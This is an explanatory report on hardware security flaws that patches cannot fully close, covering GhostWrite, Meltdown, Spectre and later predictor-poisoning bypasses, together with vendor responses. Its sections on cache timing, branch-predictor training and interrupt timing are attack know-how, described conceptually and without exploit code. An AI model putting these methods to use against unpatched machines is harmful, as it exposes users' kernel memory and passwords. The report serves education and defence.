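# Hardware and Microarchitectural Flaws That Software Patches Cannot Fully Close

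## What makes a hardware flaw different from a software flaw

A hardware flaw is a mistake in a chip, or in code permanently built into it. It becomes a security flaw when someone can use it to read, alter or stop things that the chip should protect. Meltdown and Spectre, disclosed in 2018, leak data from processors, and Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips. Ordinary software has far more security flaws, but its makers can replace the faulty code on every machine whose owner installs the update. An update can't replace a chip's transistors, though chip makers can sometimes work around a mistake by updating the small amount of changeable code inside or just above the processor. Where that fails, the flaw remains for as long as the machine is in use.

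### The layers of a computer and who can change them

How fully a flaw can be repaired depends on which layer of the machine it is in. Applications such as browsers and word processors are the top layer. Their developers can rewrite any part of them and often deliver the new version overnight. Applications run on an operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, whose core, the kernel, divides memory and processor time among them. The operating system's supplier can also replace any part of it.

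Many servers run a hypervisor below the operating system. This program divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each running its own operating system as if it had the hardware to itself. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, so unrelated customers may share a processor. Only the cloud company can update the hypervisor.

Firmware is software, stored on a device, that starts the device or runs one of its components beneath the operating system. On a PC, the main firmware, usually called the BIOS, is stored in a memory chip on the motherboard. The maker of the board or laptop has to issue updates for it, and the owner has to install them.

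Microcode is low-level control code inside the processor that turns complicated instructions into steps the circuits can carry out. Vendors can't rewrite the original copy, which is in read-only memory (ROM) on the chip, but they can add patches. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how this works on x86 chips from Intel and AMD. An update goes into a patch memory on the processor, together with a set of triggers. When the processor decodes an instruction that matches a trigger, control jumps from the ROM to the patch. The patch memory is much smaller than the ROM, which limits the room for corrections, and it loses its contents when the power goes off.

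The machine therefore has to load the correction again every time it starts. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* recommends doing this before the processor runs its first BIOS instruction, then having the operating system check whether it has a newer version. According to *Microcode updates*, a page in the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, the built-in microcode often contains bugs, and newer machines can hardly start without an update. Intel tells customers to expect a delay between its own release of new microcode and the board maker's release of a BIOS that contains it. Cloud customers cannot install the update themselves because, as ArchWiki notes, it belongs on the physical host and not in the virtual machine.

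The boot ROM holds the first code a chip runs, which is fixed at manufacture. Some designs include a way to patch it, but many do not. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of security weaknesses, lists the missing patch mechanism as *CWE-1310*. According to the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code*, flaws in ROM code without this mechanism "can never be fixed for the systems that are already in use".

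At the bottom are the transistors and wires. Changing those means making another chip.

Hardware enforces the separation between the upper layers. A processor runs every piece of code at a privilege level, which determines what that code may do. On Intel chips, applications run in "Ring 3" and the kernel in "Ring 0". RISC-V, an open specification that any company may use to build processors, has user, supervisor and machine levels. The processor also controls access to memory. Each program works with virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses, the real locations in the memory chips, using tables that the kernel maintains. The processor blocks any access that the tables don't permit.

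A cache is a small, fast memory near the processor's core that keeps copies of recently used data. Programs cannot look up what is in the cache, but they can infer it by timing reads, because cached data arrives sooner. This timing difference is a side channel, a measurable effect that reveals data a program was never given.

*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of processor flaw. In the first, the processor breaks its own specification because an instruction does something the manual rules out. In the second, which includes Meltdown and Spectre, the processor follows the specification and produces the right results, but work that it started and then discarded leaves traces in the cache. A vendor cannot fix the second kind by making the chip match its manual, because it already does.

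### Five things that can happen after someone finds a flaw

The best outcome is a complete fix through microcode or firmware. The fix for CVE-2026-20716 looks close to this. (CVE numbers are the public identifiers of security flaws.) The flaw could let a logged-in user gain extra privileges on some Intel processors, and Intel released microcode updates that it says "mitigate" the flaw. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to use without removing its cause. Strictly speaking, any microcode patch is a mitigation, because the old circuits and ROM are still there and a machine that starts without the patch still has the flaw. Some updates only add a new control to the processor, which has no effect until the operating system is changed to use it.

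Often the vendor can offer only a workaround that slows programs down. For Spectre-type leaks, MITRE's *CWE-1420* lists instructions that make the processor finish earlier work before it runs ahead. Adding one after every instruction would slow a program badly, but adding them only at a few dangerous places may barely slow it. The slowdown therefore depends a good deal on how well programmers know where the danger is, and any dangerous place they miss remains vulnerable.

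A cruder remedy is to switch off the faulty feature. The computer scientist Smruti Sarangi recalls that, because of problems in Intel's Pentium 4, prefetching (loading data before a program needs it) was temporarily disabled on machines with several processors. This works only if the designers provided a switch, and the owner loses a feature they paid for.

Vendors leave some hardware flaws unfixed. Chip makers publish lists of known design errors, called errata, and *RemembERR*, a database of those lists, holds 1,128 distinct errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. The vendors suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel errata and 28.1% of the AMD ones, or about a third overall. These are design errors of every kind, and many are obscure. Nearly half need at least two different types of trigger before they show up, so a missing workaround is weak evidence that a vendor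 left something dangerous in place. Still, vendors routinely leave errors in place. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, has a class for the worst of them, Category A, which *Silicon Errata and Software Workarounds* (Deacon, 2015) describes as critical errors "without a viable workaround". In late November 2026, Intel documented an erratum in Hyper-Threading, the feature that lets one core run two threads, that can cause one thread to delay the other. It has no known bearing on security. Intel marked it "No Fix" but noted that a BIOS mitigation may be possible, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned*.

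The last option is to replace the part. The famous example is the Pentium division bug of 1994, which made some processors get divisions wrong and, by Sarangi's account, led to a recall costing $475 million. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* suggests that this episode pushed manufacturers to develop microcode updates. If so, these updates, which much of processor security now depends on, began as a way to avoid recalls.

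A single flaw may have several of these outcomes, with a microcode update for recent chips, a slow workaround for older ones and nothing for the oldest. The residual flaw is whatever stays open after every fix that anyone can deliver to hardware already sold. It may be the whole flaw or a small part of it. SecurityWeek quotes MITRE's August 2025 warning about such weaknesses: "once embedded in silicon, they constrain software, firmware, and system-level mitigations".

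### A worked example: GhostWrite

GhostWrite is a flaw in the XuanTie C910 and C920, two RISC-V processors made by T-Head, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomas and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany found it by running the same instructions on processors from several makers and looking for any chip that produced a different result.

The fault is in the vector unit, the part of a processor that applies one operation to many numbers at once. When a program stores data, the processor should translate the virtual address and check the program's rights before writing to memory. Eight vector instructions on these chips skip both steps. The processor treats the address as a physical one and writes a byte there, whatever the program's privilege level. In the researchers' tests, the chip's internal event counters recorded no address translation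 or cache activity during these writes. The byte evidently goes straight to memory, bypassing every protection the operating system has set up.

A program that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the kernel. On three test boards, the researchers' attack took less than a second and worked every time. They could also read anywhere in memory by altering the tables that control address translation. This took between 32 and 94 seconds and succeeded in all 20 attempts. Running the attack inside a container, a common way to isolate a program from the rest of a server, made no difference.

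On an Intel or AMD processor, the vendor might have fixed the bug with microcode. Thomas and colleagues point out that the simplicity of RISC-V chips did not prevent the bug but does rule out that repair. The researchers told T-Head in February 2024, and the company acknowledged and reproduced the bug, according to Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access*. There was still no update when CISPA made the flaw public that August, Michely (2024) reported for the institute in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*. The remaining option was to turn off the vector unit, which makes the processor reject all vector instructions, including the sound ones. Linux has done this automatically since version 6.14. Scaleway, a cloud company that rents out C910 machines, sent its customers instructions for patching their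 kernels by hand.

With the vector unit disabled, the C910 copied blocks of memory up to 33% more slowly and filled them up to 8% more slowly. Early press coverage, including in Tom's Hardware, gave a figure of up to 77%, but the 2025 paper reports that figure for memory copying on the C908, a sister chip with a different flaw and the same remedy. All these figures come from tests of single operations. The researchers could not measure the effect on a whole system because no Linux distribution yet used the vector unit in its kernel or standard libraries. The loss was therefore probably small for most software of the time. It mainly affects those who bought the chip for work that needs vectors, and it will grow as more software relies on them.

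Strictly speaking, a patched C910 has no residual flaw, but the patch disables some of the chip's functions. Another T-Head chip, the C906, has a flaw with no mitigation. Thomas and colleagues found a short sequence of instructions that any program can use to freeze the chip until someone restarts the machine. The instructions belong to a set that T-Head added itself. Clearing one bit should disable that set, but T-Head's documentation treats the bit as one nobody should clear, and the researchers could not clear it when they tried. Freezing a machine is much less serious than taking it over, but the comparison suggests that mitigating a flaw can depend on whether the designer included a working way to disable the affected feature years before anyone found the bug.

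### What an attacker needs first

To use GhostWrite, an attacker must already be running a program on the machine. This requirement is a precondition, something an attacker must have before a flaw is usable. Tenable's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024) records a severity of 8.4 out of 10 and lists the attack as local, with no special privileges needed.

Some flaws can be exploited only by attackers with much more access. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20917* (2026) reproduces Intel's description of a data leak that requires a privileged user, someone who already controls the system software. Such a user can do nearly anything on the machine, but the leak matters where the hardware is supposed to keep secrets even from whoever runs it, as some cloud services promise their customers. Other attacks require physical access to the device. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* includes poorly protected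 debugging connections and weak defences against voltage glitches, brief disturbances of the power supply that make a chip skip or garble a step.

| Precondition | What the attacker already has | Example | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local code | The ability to run a program on the machine, even with no special rights | GhostWrite | Shared servers, and any device that runs untrusted programs |
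| Control of the host | Administrator, kernel or hypervisor rights | CVE-2026-20917 | Cloud customers who want protection from their own provider |
| Radio range | A transmitter close enough for the target to receive | A flaw in a phone's baseband chip, which handles the mobile connection | Phones and other wireless devices |
| Physical access | The device in hand, often with its case open | An unprotected debugging connection, or a voltage glitch | Lost, stolen or seized devices |

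Most flaws in processors, memory and firmware do not by themselves let an outsider into a machine. An intruder typically gets in another way, such as through a stolen password or a browser bug, and then uses a hardware flaw to move from an ordinary account to the kernel or from one virtual machine to another on the same host. Radio flaws are the main exception, since a device may process a hostile signal before its owner has done anything.

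Attackers can also run local code more easily than the term suggests. MITRE's entry on transient execution lists code confined to a software sandbox as a possible starting point for some leaks, and browsers run scripts from web pages in such a sandbox. Cloud companies also let anyone who can pay run code on their processors.

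## How Meltdown and Spectre leak data

Meltdown and Spectre both exploit work that the processor starts and then discards, and neither needs a bug in the operating system. Several research groups found the flaws independently. Horn, a member of one of these groups, Google's security team Project Zero, reported his findings to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017 (Horn, 2018). The flaws became public the following January.

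### How a processor runs ahead

When a value isn't in the cache, the processor has to fetch it from main memory, which typically takes more than 100 clock cycles. A processor that simply waited would be idle much of the time. Out-of-order execution avoids some of the waiting by starting any later instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are unfinished. The processor holds the results in a queue, the reorder buffer, and makes them final ("retires" them) in the program's original order. The technique goes back to an algorithm Robert Tomasulo developed in 1967.

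Branches, the instructions that decide what runs next, make this harder. A conditional branch chooses between two paths based on a test. An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program looks up, so it can have many destinations. If a branch depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor doesn't know which instructions come next.

When a processor reaches a branch before it knows which path to take, it guesses using a branch predictor, which records how recent branches turned out and where they led. The processor saves a checkpoint and runs instructions along the predicted path, discarding the results if the guess was wrong. This is called speculative execution. A right guess saves a lot of time, and a wrong one takes about as long as waiting would have. The processor can run many instructions before it detects a wrong guess. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin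 and colleagues (2018) put 188 simple instructions between a branch and the instruction that leaked data, and their attack on a Surface Pro 3 still worked.

Instructions whose results the processor later discards are called transient. After a wrong guess, the processor restores its registers, which hold the values it is working on, to their earlier state, but it does not undo changes to the cache. Designers had long assumed that this was harmless because the program still produced correct results.

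### How one byte becomes a delay

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) explains the leak with a toy example in which the attacker wants to recover a byte whose value is 84, the code for a capital T. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker sets aside 256 blocks of memory, numbered 0 to 255, and ensures that none of them is in the cache. A transient instruction then reads from the block whose number equals the byte. This loads a cache line, the small chunk in which a cache stores data, from block 84. The processor discards the result of the read but leaves the line in the cache.

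The attacker now reads one line from each block and times every read. The line from block 84 arrives quickly and the other 255 arrive slowly, so the byte was 84. The blocks have to be far apart in memory because processors also fetch neighbouring data automatically, which would make other lines arrive quickly too.

This method of watching a cache, Flush+Reload, is older than Meltdown and Spectre. The 2018 attacks added a way to get someone else's data into a transient instruction.

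### Meltdown: a forbidden read

Before 2018, operating systems usually mapped the kernel's memory into every program's address space, the set of virtual addresses that the program can use. This made switching between program and kernel fast, and a permission setting blocked the program from accessing the kernel's part. That part typically mapped all the machine's physical memory, so a program that could read it could also read other programs' data.

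In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte at a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and checks the permission at the same time, but it acts on a failed check only when the instruction retires. Until then, later instructions can use the byte, and one of them uses its value to select which of the 256 cache lines to load. When the forbidden read retires, the processor raises an exception (an error that would normally end the program) and discards the results of the later instructions. The attacker's program survives or suppresses the exception, times access to the 256 lines to recover the byte, and moves on to the next address.

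Meltdown is a race between the transient instruction and the exception. If the exception wins, the instruction often reads a zero because the processor has already cleared the register, so the attacker tries again before accepting a zero as the real value. Randomizing the kernel's address offers little protection, because on a machine with 8 GB of memory, the attacker needs at most 128 guesses to find where the kernel maps physical memory.

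### Spectre variant 1: a check guessed wrongly

In a Spectre attack, the hardware allows the code that reads the secret to read it. The attacker makes that code read the secret transiently, in a way the program's own rules forbid. Variant 1 exploits bounds checks. Programs keep much of their data in arrays, which are numbered lists of values, and before reading an entry they check that its number is within the list. If an array has 16 entries and someone asks for entry 5,000, the check should reject the request.

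The attacker first makes a series of valid requests, which train the branch predictor to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests an entry far outside the array, at a position chosen to fall on a secret byte. If the array's length is not in the cache, the processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret byte while it waits for the length. If the program then uses that byte to choose another memory location to read, the secret determines which cache line is loaded. When the length arrives, the processor abandons the work and the program correctly refuses the request. The attacker then finds the fast line, as before.

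The victim's code must contain this pattern of a check followed by two linked reads. Horn had not found a usable example in existing code, so he created one with eBPF, a Linux feature that let ordinary users hand small programs to the kernel to run. Attackers can supply code to web browsers in a similar way, through scripts. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers had a second thread count continuously and used the count as a clock.

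### Spectre variant 2: a poisoned destination

Variant 2 exploits the prediction of indirect branches. The processor predicts where these branches will go using a table of recent destinations, the branch target buffer. To save space, the table identifies each branch by only part of its address. Horn found that the general predictor in Intel's Haswell generation used only the lower 31 bits. Branches in two different programs can therefore match the same entry, allowing one program to influence the processor's predictions for the other.

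The attacker first finds a gadget in the victim's memory, a short run of existing instructions that would leak data if it ran with the right values. The attacker's program then repeatedly branches to the gadget's address until the predictor predicts that destination. When the victim reaches its indirect branch before the real destination is known, the processor runs the gadget transiently with the victim's access rights. The gadget leaves a trace in the cache, and the victim continues normally.

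This is more worrying than variant 1 in one respect, because the victim's code doesn't have to contain a suitable bounds check or use the gadget in normal operation. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a small Windows program they had written, using a gadget from one of Windows' shared libraries. An early defence was retpoline, a way of compiling programs so that they avoid the poisoned table.

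### What the researchers read in 2018

Lipp and colleagues got Meltdown to work on Intel processors ranging from a cheap Celeron to the Core i7-8700K, and on Intel servers rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. They read saved passwords from Firefox. On Windows, they leaked part of the kernel and confirmed with a debugger that the data was genuine. The final version of their paper adds a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone, whose main processor cores were Samsung's own design. The attack failed on AMD processors and on the other Arm designs they tried, although Arm listed the Cortex-A75, which it was about to release, as vulnerable.

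Spectre affected more kinds of chip than Meltdown. Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on three generations of Intel processors, AMD's Ryzen, and several Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

The Meltdown rates below are from the final paper. Kocher and colleagues measured the rate for the demonstration program, and Horn measured the two Spectre rates for kernel memory.

| Attack | Processor | What it read | Bytes per second |
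|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Intel Core i7-8700K | Kernel memory already in the nearest cache | Up to 582,000 |
| Meltdown | Intel Core i7-6700K | Kernel memory in a more distant cache | 12,400 |
| Meltdown | Most systems tested | Kernel memory in no cache | Under 10, or 3,200 after optimisation |
| Spectre variant 1 | Intel Core i7-4650U | A secret inside a demonstration program | About 10,000 |
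| Spectre variant 1 | Intel Haswell Xeon | Kernel memory, read by an ordinary user | About 2,000 |
| Spectre variant 2 | Intel Haswell Xeon | The host's kernel memory, read from a virtual machine | About 1,500 |

At its fastest, Meltdown had an error rate as low as 0.003%, but on one Xeon server processor more than a tenth of the bytes were wrong. A slower version of the attack averaged 137,000 bytes per second with no errors.

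Even a slow attack can steal a password, because an attacker who knows where it is needs to read only a few bytes. Copying 16 GB would take about eight hours at the top rate and about 50 years at ten bytes per second. Preparation is often a bigger obstacle than speed. Horn's variant 2 attack required administrator rights inside the virtual machine and a specific version of the Debian Linux kernel on the host. Setup also took 10 to 30 minutes on a host with 64 GB of memory.

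All of these results come from machines that did not yet have the fixes. They show how exposed computers were at the start of 2018, but give little indication of what the same attacks would achieve on a patched machine now.

### Why new chips could stop Meltdown but not Spectre

*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) separates the two families by what triggers transient execution. The trigger is a wrong prediction in Spectre and a fault, meaning an instruction that the processor is going to reject, in Meltdown.

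Chip designers can fix Meltdown in hardware by having the processor pass a dummy value to later instructions when a read fails its permission check, so those instructions have no secret to leak. AMD's processors already did this, and Intel advertised resistance to the original Meltdown attack from its Whiskey Lake generation onwards. The fix hardly affects performance, since normal programs have no reason to make forbidden reads.

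To protect processors already sold from Meltdown, operating systems adopted KAISER, a kernel change designed for a different problem. It removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address space, so a Meltdown attack has almost nothing to read. Lipp and colleagues found that it worked. But x86 processors need a few kilobytes of kernel memory to stay in that address space, and these remain readable. This small residual flaw exposes no passwords, but it may expose addresses that reveal where the rest of the kernel is.

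Unlike Meltdown, Spectre involves no forbidden read that the processor could block, because the victim is allowed to read its own memory. The processor goes wrong only because it acts before it knows how a branch will turn out, which is the purpose of prediction. A designer could make every read wait until all earlier branches were settled, but this would lose much of the speed that prediction provides. Hiding the traces in the cache isn't enough either. Kocher and colleagues point out that transient work can also have other visible effects, such as a busy multiplier or extra traffic on the connection to memory. Canella and colleagues conclude that stopping Spectre takes careful design of hardware and software together.

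The Meltdown fix in new chips is also limited to one of the many checks that processors carry out. Canella and colleagues found two more Meltdown-type leaks, and one of them worked on AMD chips, which people had assumed were immune.

In August 2018, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues presented *Foreshadow*, which describes a related but more serious attack of the same name. The attack first targeted SGX, an Intel feature that creates sealed areas of memory, called enclaves, which even the operating system isn't supposed to read. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from enclaves supplied by Intel. According to Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues, the technique also let a virtual machine read physical memory belonging to the hypervisor or to other virtual machines.

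Another group of Meltdown-type attacks, called microarchitectural data sampling, picks up data as it passes through small buffers inside the processor. The Meltdown researchers had leaked data that the processor was not allowed to cache. They suspected that it came from one of these buffers but left the question for later work. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) showed that an ordinary program could recover data the kernel had just written from the store buffer, where writes wait before reaching the cache. They also found that some leaks begin with a microcode assist, in which the processor uses its microcode to finish an awkward operation, so chip designers had to check a wider range of events.

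Linux reports which known flaws a processor has. An example in MITRE's entry on transient execution lists 12 flaws for one processor, including Meltdown, both Spectre variants, Foreshadow (as "l1tf") and data sampling (as "mds").

### Can software protect secrets inside one address space?

Many systems run code from people who don't trust each other inside a single process, where it shares one address space. Browsers used to do this with scripts from different websites. The programming language, rather than the hardware, separates the scripts through checks such as the bounds check in variant 1. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) argues that these checks can no longer protect secrets on modern processors. The researchers worked at Google, several of them on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and had tried hard to make the checks hold.

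Giving scripts a coarse clock is an obvious defence, but an attacker can still tell a fast read from a slow one by repeating the operation until the differences add up. On a 3 GHz processor, the gap between two levels of cache might be 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks that programming languages offer often tick only every 1,000 nanoseconds. If each run contributes a difference of δ, and the clock's reading can be off by at most B, then about B/δ runs are enough, which in this case is 1,000/3, or roughly 334.

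They argue that almost any optimisation is open to this, because an attacker can repeatedly trigger any optimisation worth having. One that stopped working after a certain number of repetitions would save only a fixed amount of time, which becomes negligible in a long program.

A universal read gadget is a routine that follows every rule of its language but can still read any bit in its process's memory. Researchers have listed eight common language features that could be used to build one, including bounds checks, function calls and switch statements. They built working examples for JavaScript and for WebAssembly, another format for code in web pages.

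The researchers then tried to stop their own attacks. Adding an instruction before every branch to hold back later reads made a standard JavaScript benchmark 2.8 times slower. A faster method turns the result of each check into a number and combines it with the address of every later read, so that a read on a wrongly predicted path goes to a harmless location. This method caused a 19% slowdown, but it protects only against variant 1. It is also fragile. While the team was working on these defences, an engineer added an unrelated optimisation to V8 that silently removed some of them.

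Variant 4 was harder to defend against. The processor runs a read ahead of an earlier write to the same location, and so briefly works with the old value. Google's researchers wrote that "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of." Fixing just one part of the compiler might have taken years with no guarantee of success, and Chrome also contained millions of lines of C++ that would have needed protection. Google stopped relying on such fixes as its main defence and moved websites into separate processes.

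The evidence is strong, but it doesn't quite establish that software protection is impossible. McIlroy and colleagues sketch a proof that their lower-overhead method works against variant 1, within a simplified model of a processor. For variant 4, Intel and AMD provided a setting, off by default, that prevents the risky reads. The team, which had the most to gain from finding a complete defence, showed that nobody had one that worked without slowing a browser too much.

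The timing argument also holds only if the attacker has a clock that keeps roughly correct time over a long run and can repeat the operation freely. Taking every clock away from a script is difficult because a counter in shared memory can serve as one, as the Chrome attack showed. Cloudflare Workers, which runs many customers' scripts in one process, tries to do this by stopping their clock while they run, and researchers have tested an attack there too.

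The model behind the argument also leaves out noise, which is present on real machines. With a coarse clock, the team's JavaScript attack leaked a little over 10 bytes per second. Their variant 4 attack was right only 0.01% of the time at first, and 20% at best. Coarse clocks slow attackers down, but at 10 bytes per second an attacker can still read a 32-byte encryption key in about three seconds. MITRE rates limits on timers as only an extra layer of defence, and rates the effectiveness of separate processes as "High".

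Separate processes help because the attacker's code and the secret no longer share an address space. If each website has its own process, a script that gets past a bounds check can reach only its own site's data, because other sites' memory has no address in that process. This relies on the hardware rather than the language to keep sites apart, so it works only if the hardware's checks hold during transient execution. Those checks fail in Meltdown and related attacks.

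Processes on the same core can still share a cache and a branch predictor. Variant 2 uses this sharing to attack one process from another, and Horn used it to attack a host from inside a virtual machine. An attacker can also exploit wrong guesses that the processor makes while running the kernel, which handles requests from every process. McIlroy and colleagues tested only attacks within a single process, so their results don't measure how much an attacker can still read across the process boundary that Chrome now relies on.

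## Why the fixes for Spectre keep being bypassed

Spectre variant 2 has needed more rounds of fixes than any other variant. The attacker trains the branch predictor so that the victim's indirect branch briefly runs a gadget that leaks data. Nobody can remove prediction from a chip already sold, so the defences try to stop the attacker's training from affecting the victim. Each defence depended on an assumption about how the predictor works, and experiments have disproved most of these assumptions.

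### Retpoline and Retbleed

Retpoline turns every indirect jump or call into a return, the instruction that ends a function and goes back to the code that called it. Processors predict returns using a short list of addresses called the return stack buffer. Each call adds an address to the list, and each return takes the newest one off. Retpoline adds the address of harmless code just before the return, so the processor runs ahead into that code. Its designers assumed that the processor would always predict returns from this list and never from the table that attackers could poison.

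According to *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026), AMD at first recommended a simpler fix, which was to add an instruction before each indirect branch to make the processor wait. Researchers showed that this was not enough, and AMD adopted retpoline too.

In their 2022 paper *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi leaked kernel memory from fully patched Intel and AMD machines by attacking return instructions. On Intel chips, a long run of returns can empty the processor's list of expected return addresses, and the processor then predicts the next return as if it were an indirect branch. All About Circuits reports that on AMD chips this can happen whatever the list contains, and that the researchers found 1,069 vulnerable returns across 96 system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel).

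One fix for Intel chips tracks how deeply function calls are nested and refills the processor's list of predicted return addresses when it runs out. AMD's fix, jmp2ret, sends every return in the kernel through one shared return instruction and cleans the predictor's entry for that instruction whenever a program enters the kernel. AMD's fix works only if nothing can poison the prediction between the cleaning and the return.

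### AMD's return protections and Inception

An AMD processor uses its branch predictor before it decodes the next instruction, so it can predict a branch where there isn't one. It detects the mistake too quickly for an attacker to leak arbitrary memory. But when it wrongly predicts a call, it also adds an address to its list of return addresses before checking that the call exists.

*Inception* (Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi, 2023) used a loop of these imaginary calls to fill the list with an address of the attacker's choice while the kernel was running. At the kernel's next return, the processor ran ahead to that address, this time for long enough to leak data. The attack read kernel memory at 39 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 with every relevant mitigation switched on.

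AMD responded by replacing jmp2ret with Safe RET, which moves the cleaning to just before each return. Safe RET makes a dummy call that puts a safe address on top of the list. Only two instructions then run before the processor uses that address, and the second is the return itself.

### Intel's separated predictions

Intel's newer processors have a hardware defence called eIBRS, which keeps branch predictions learned in user programs separate from those the kernel uses. This should prevent a program from influencing where the processor predicts the kernel will jump.

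However, the branch predictor also uses the history of recently run branches, and eIBRS did not keep a user program's history separate from the kernel's. In Branch History Injection (2022), a program arranges this history before entering the kernel so that the processor predicts the wrong destination from among those the kernel has used. Many thought the attack was impractical unless ordinary users could load eBPF programs into the kernel, which Linux by then prevented by default. Researchers later carried it out without loading any code into the kernel. Intel then recommended clearing the history on every entry to the kernel, with a software loop on older chips and a hardware control on newer ones.

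Those measures were still designed for harmful training that comes from outside the kernel. In the Training Solo attacks (2025), the attacker gets the kernel to do the training itself, which is possible because two branches inside the kernel can share a predictor entry. Even perfect separation between user and kernel would not stop this. Several of the attacks use filters written in classic BPF, an older and more limited language, which ordinary users can still load. Intel advised clearing the branch history after such filters run and introduced an instruction that acts as a barrier in that history. AMD considers the techniques "not applicable to AMD products", according to a list of bulletins from the server maker MiTAC Computing.

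The separation itself was also faulty. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), found that the predictor receives its updates late and can associate them with the wrong privilege level, so a prediction learned in a user program can be labelled as the kernel's. The flaw has existed since eIBRS was introduced in late 2018, and the researchers used it to read a Linux password file in a live demonstration, as Grunwald (2025) reports in *Black Hat*. Intel corrected it with microcode, and AMD said in *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) that its processors were not affected.

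Microcode can also cause problems. The indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB) is a command that should discard all the processor's indirect branch predictions, and many defences use it as a last resort. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that two Intel core designs kept some return predictions after the command, and he blamed buggy microcode.

### VMScape: from a virtual machine to its host

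Besides separating user from kernel, a processor must separate a virtual machine (the guest) from the computer it runs on (the host). *VMScape* (2025) found that the predictor on every AMD Zen processor, including the latest Zen 5, did not distinguish guest from host. A customer's virtual machine could therefore train predictions that a program on the host would use. The researchers read the memory of QEMU, the host program that manages the virtual machine, at 32 bytes per second on Zen 4.

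Kaspersky points out that some earlier studies of attacks on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already put malware on the host. VMScape needs only a rented virtual machine, which makes it more relevant to cloud companies than most of the attacks above. Linux now flushes the predictor after a guest runs and before the managing program resumes.

### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

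Most of these defences clean the predictor, or separate its contents, slightly before the processor uses it. Trujillo and Yan call attacks on this gap TONTOU, short for "time of neutralization to time of use". Designers had treated the gap as safe because only the kernel's own code runs in it.

An interrupt makes the processor pause its work and run a short routine called a handler, for example when a timer expires or a network packet arrives. Interrupts can come at almost any moment, including in the gap. Linux lets any program set very precise timers, so an attacker can aim an interrupt at the kernel, a technique called Interrupt Injection.

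With well-chosen timings, up to 97% of interrupts on AMD's Zen 2 and 99% on Zen 4 landed somewhere within a short system call. The best rates on Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake were 11% and 45%. Safe RET's gap is much smaller, at only six bytes of code. Pushing those bytes out of the nearest caches delayed the processor there, which made the gap easier to hit. Between 5% and 12% of the interrupts then landed in it. In about 2% of cases, the attacker also controlled the values needed for a leak.

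The attack on AMD processors combines the interrupt with Inception. After Safe RET cleans the return list, the handler starts, and Inception refills the list before the kernel reaches its return. The attack on Intel processors uses the handler's effect on branch history. If the same interrupt comes before two different kernel branches, both have a similar recent history, and the processor may use its record of one branch to predict the other.

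Trujillo and Yan tested both methods on code they had added to the kernel. The processor made the intended wrong prediction in 0.75% of attempts on Zen 2, 0.22% on Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Cascade Lake Refresh. It never did so on Zen 4, where Inception corrupts only part of the list, though the researchers think a variation might succeed. Intel's hardware control for branch history blocked the attack on Raptor Lake but failed on the newer Arrow Lake. The setting evidently works differently on the two chips despite having the same name, so test results from one generation are weak evidence about another.

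The researchers built a complete attack only for Zen 2, on a machine with 16 GB of memory and Linux's default mitigations. The attack located the kernel in memory in all ten attempts, typically in about nine minutes. It then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. At that speed an attacker needs a small target, so the researchers looked for the file that holds the system's password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords). They found it in 5 of 10 attempts, and the attempts averaged 18 minutes.

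These results come from a program that used all eight cores to attack the kernel of the machine it was running on. A busy shared server would probably be a harder target. But the attack needs no special privileges, and a 50% chance of finding the password file is enough for an attacker who can try again.

### How AMD, Intel and Arm responded

Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about the attack in February 2026 and Arm in April. The three companies reached different conclusions.

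| Company | Response | Consequence for machines in service |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Its engineers wrote a patch for Linux | Zen 1 to Zen 4 machines need a kernel that includes the patch |
| Intel | Existing guidance covers the behaviour, and no more is planned | Owners have nothing new to install, and Linux's default settings do not prevent the wrong predictions |
| Arm | The behaviour is "passive leakage", which Arm does not actively protect against | Owners have nothing new to install, and the researchers did not test Arm chips |

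AMD's patch, dated 2 June, makes the kernel behave as though Safe RET had already finished when an interrupt arrives in the middle of it, so no vulnerable return runs afterwards. Old processors can get this fix as easily as new ones if their owners update Linux. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists the affected processors and links the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET, but it gives no CVE number or kernel version. The Hacker News notes that administrators have to know the patch's title to check whether they have it.

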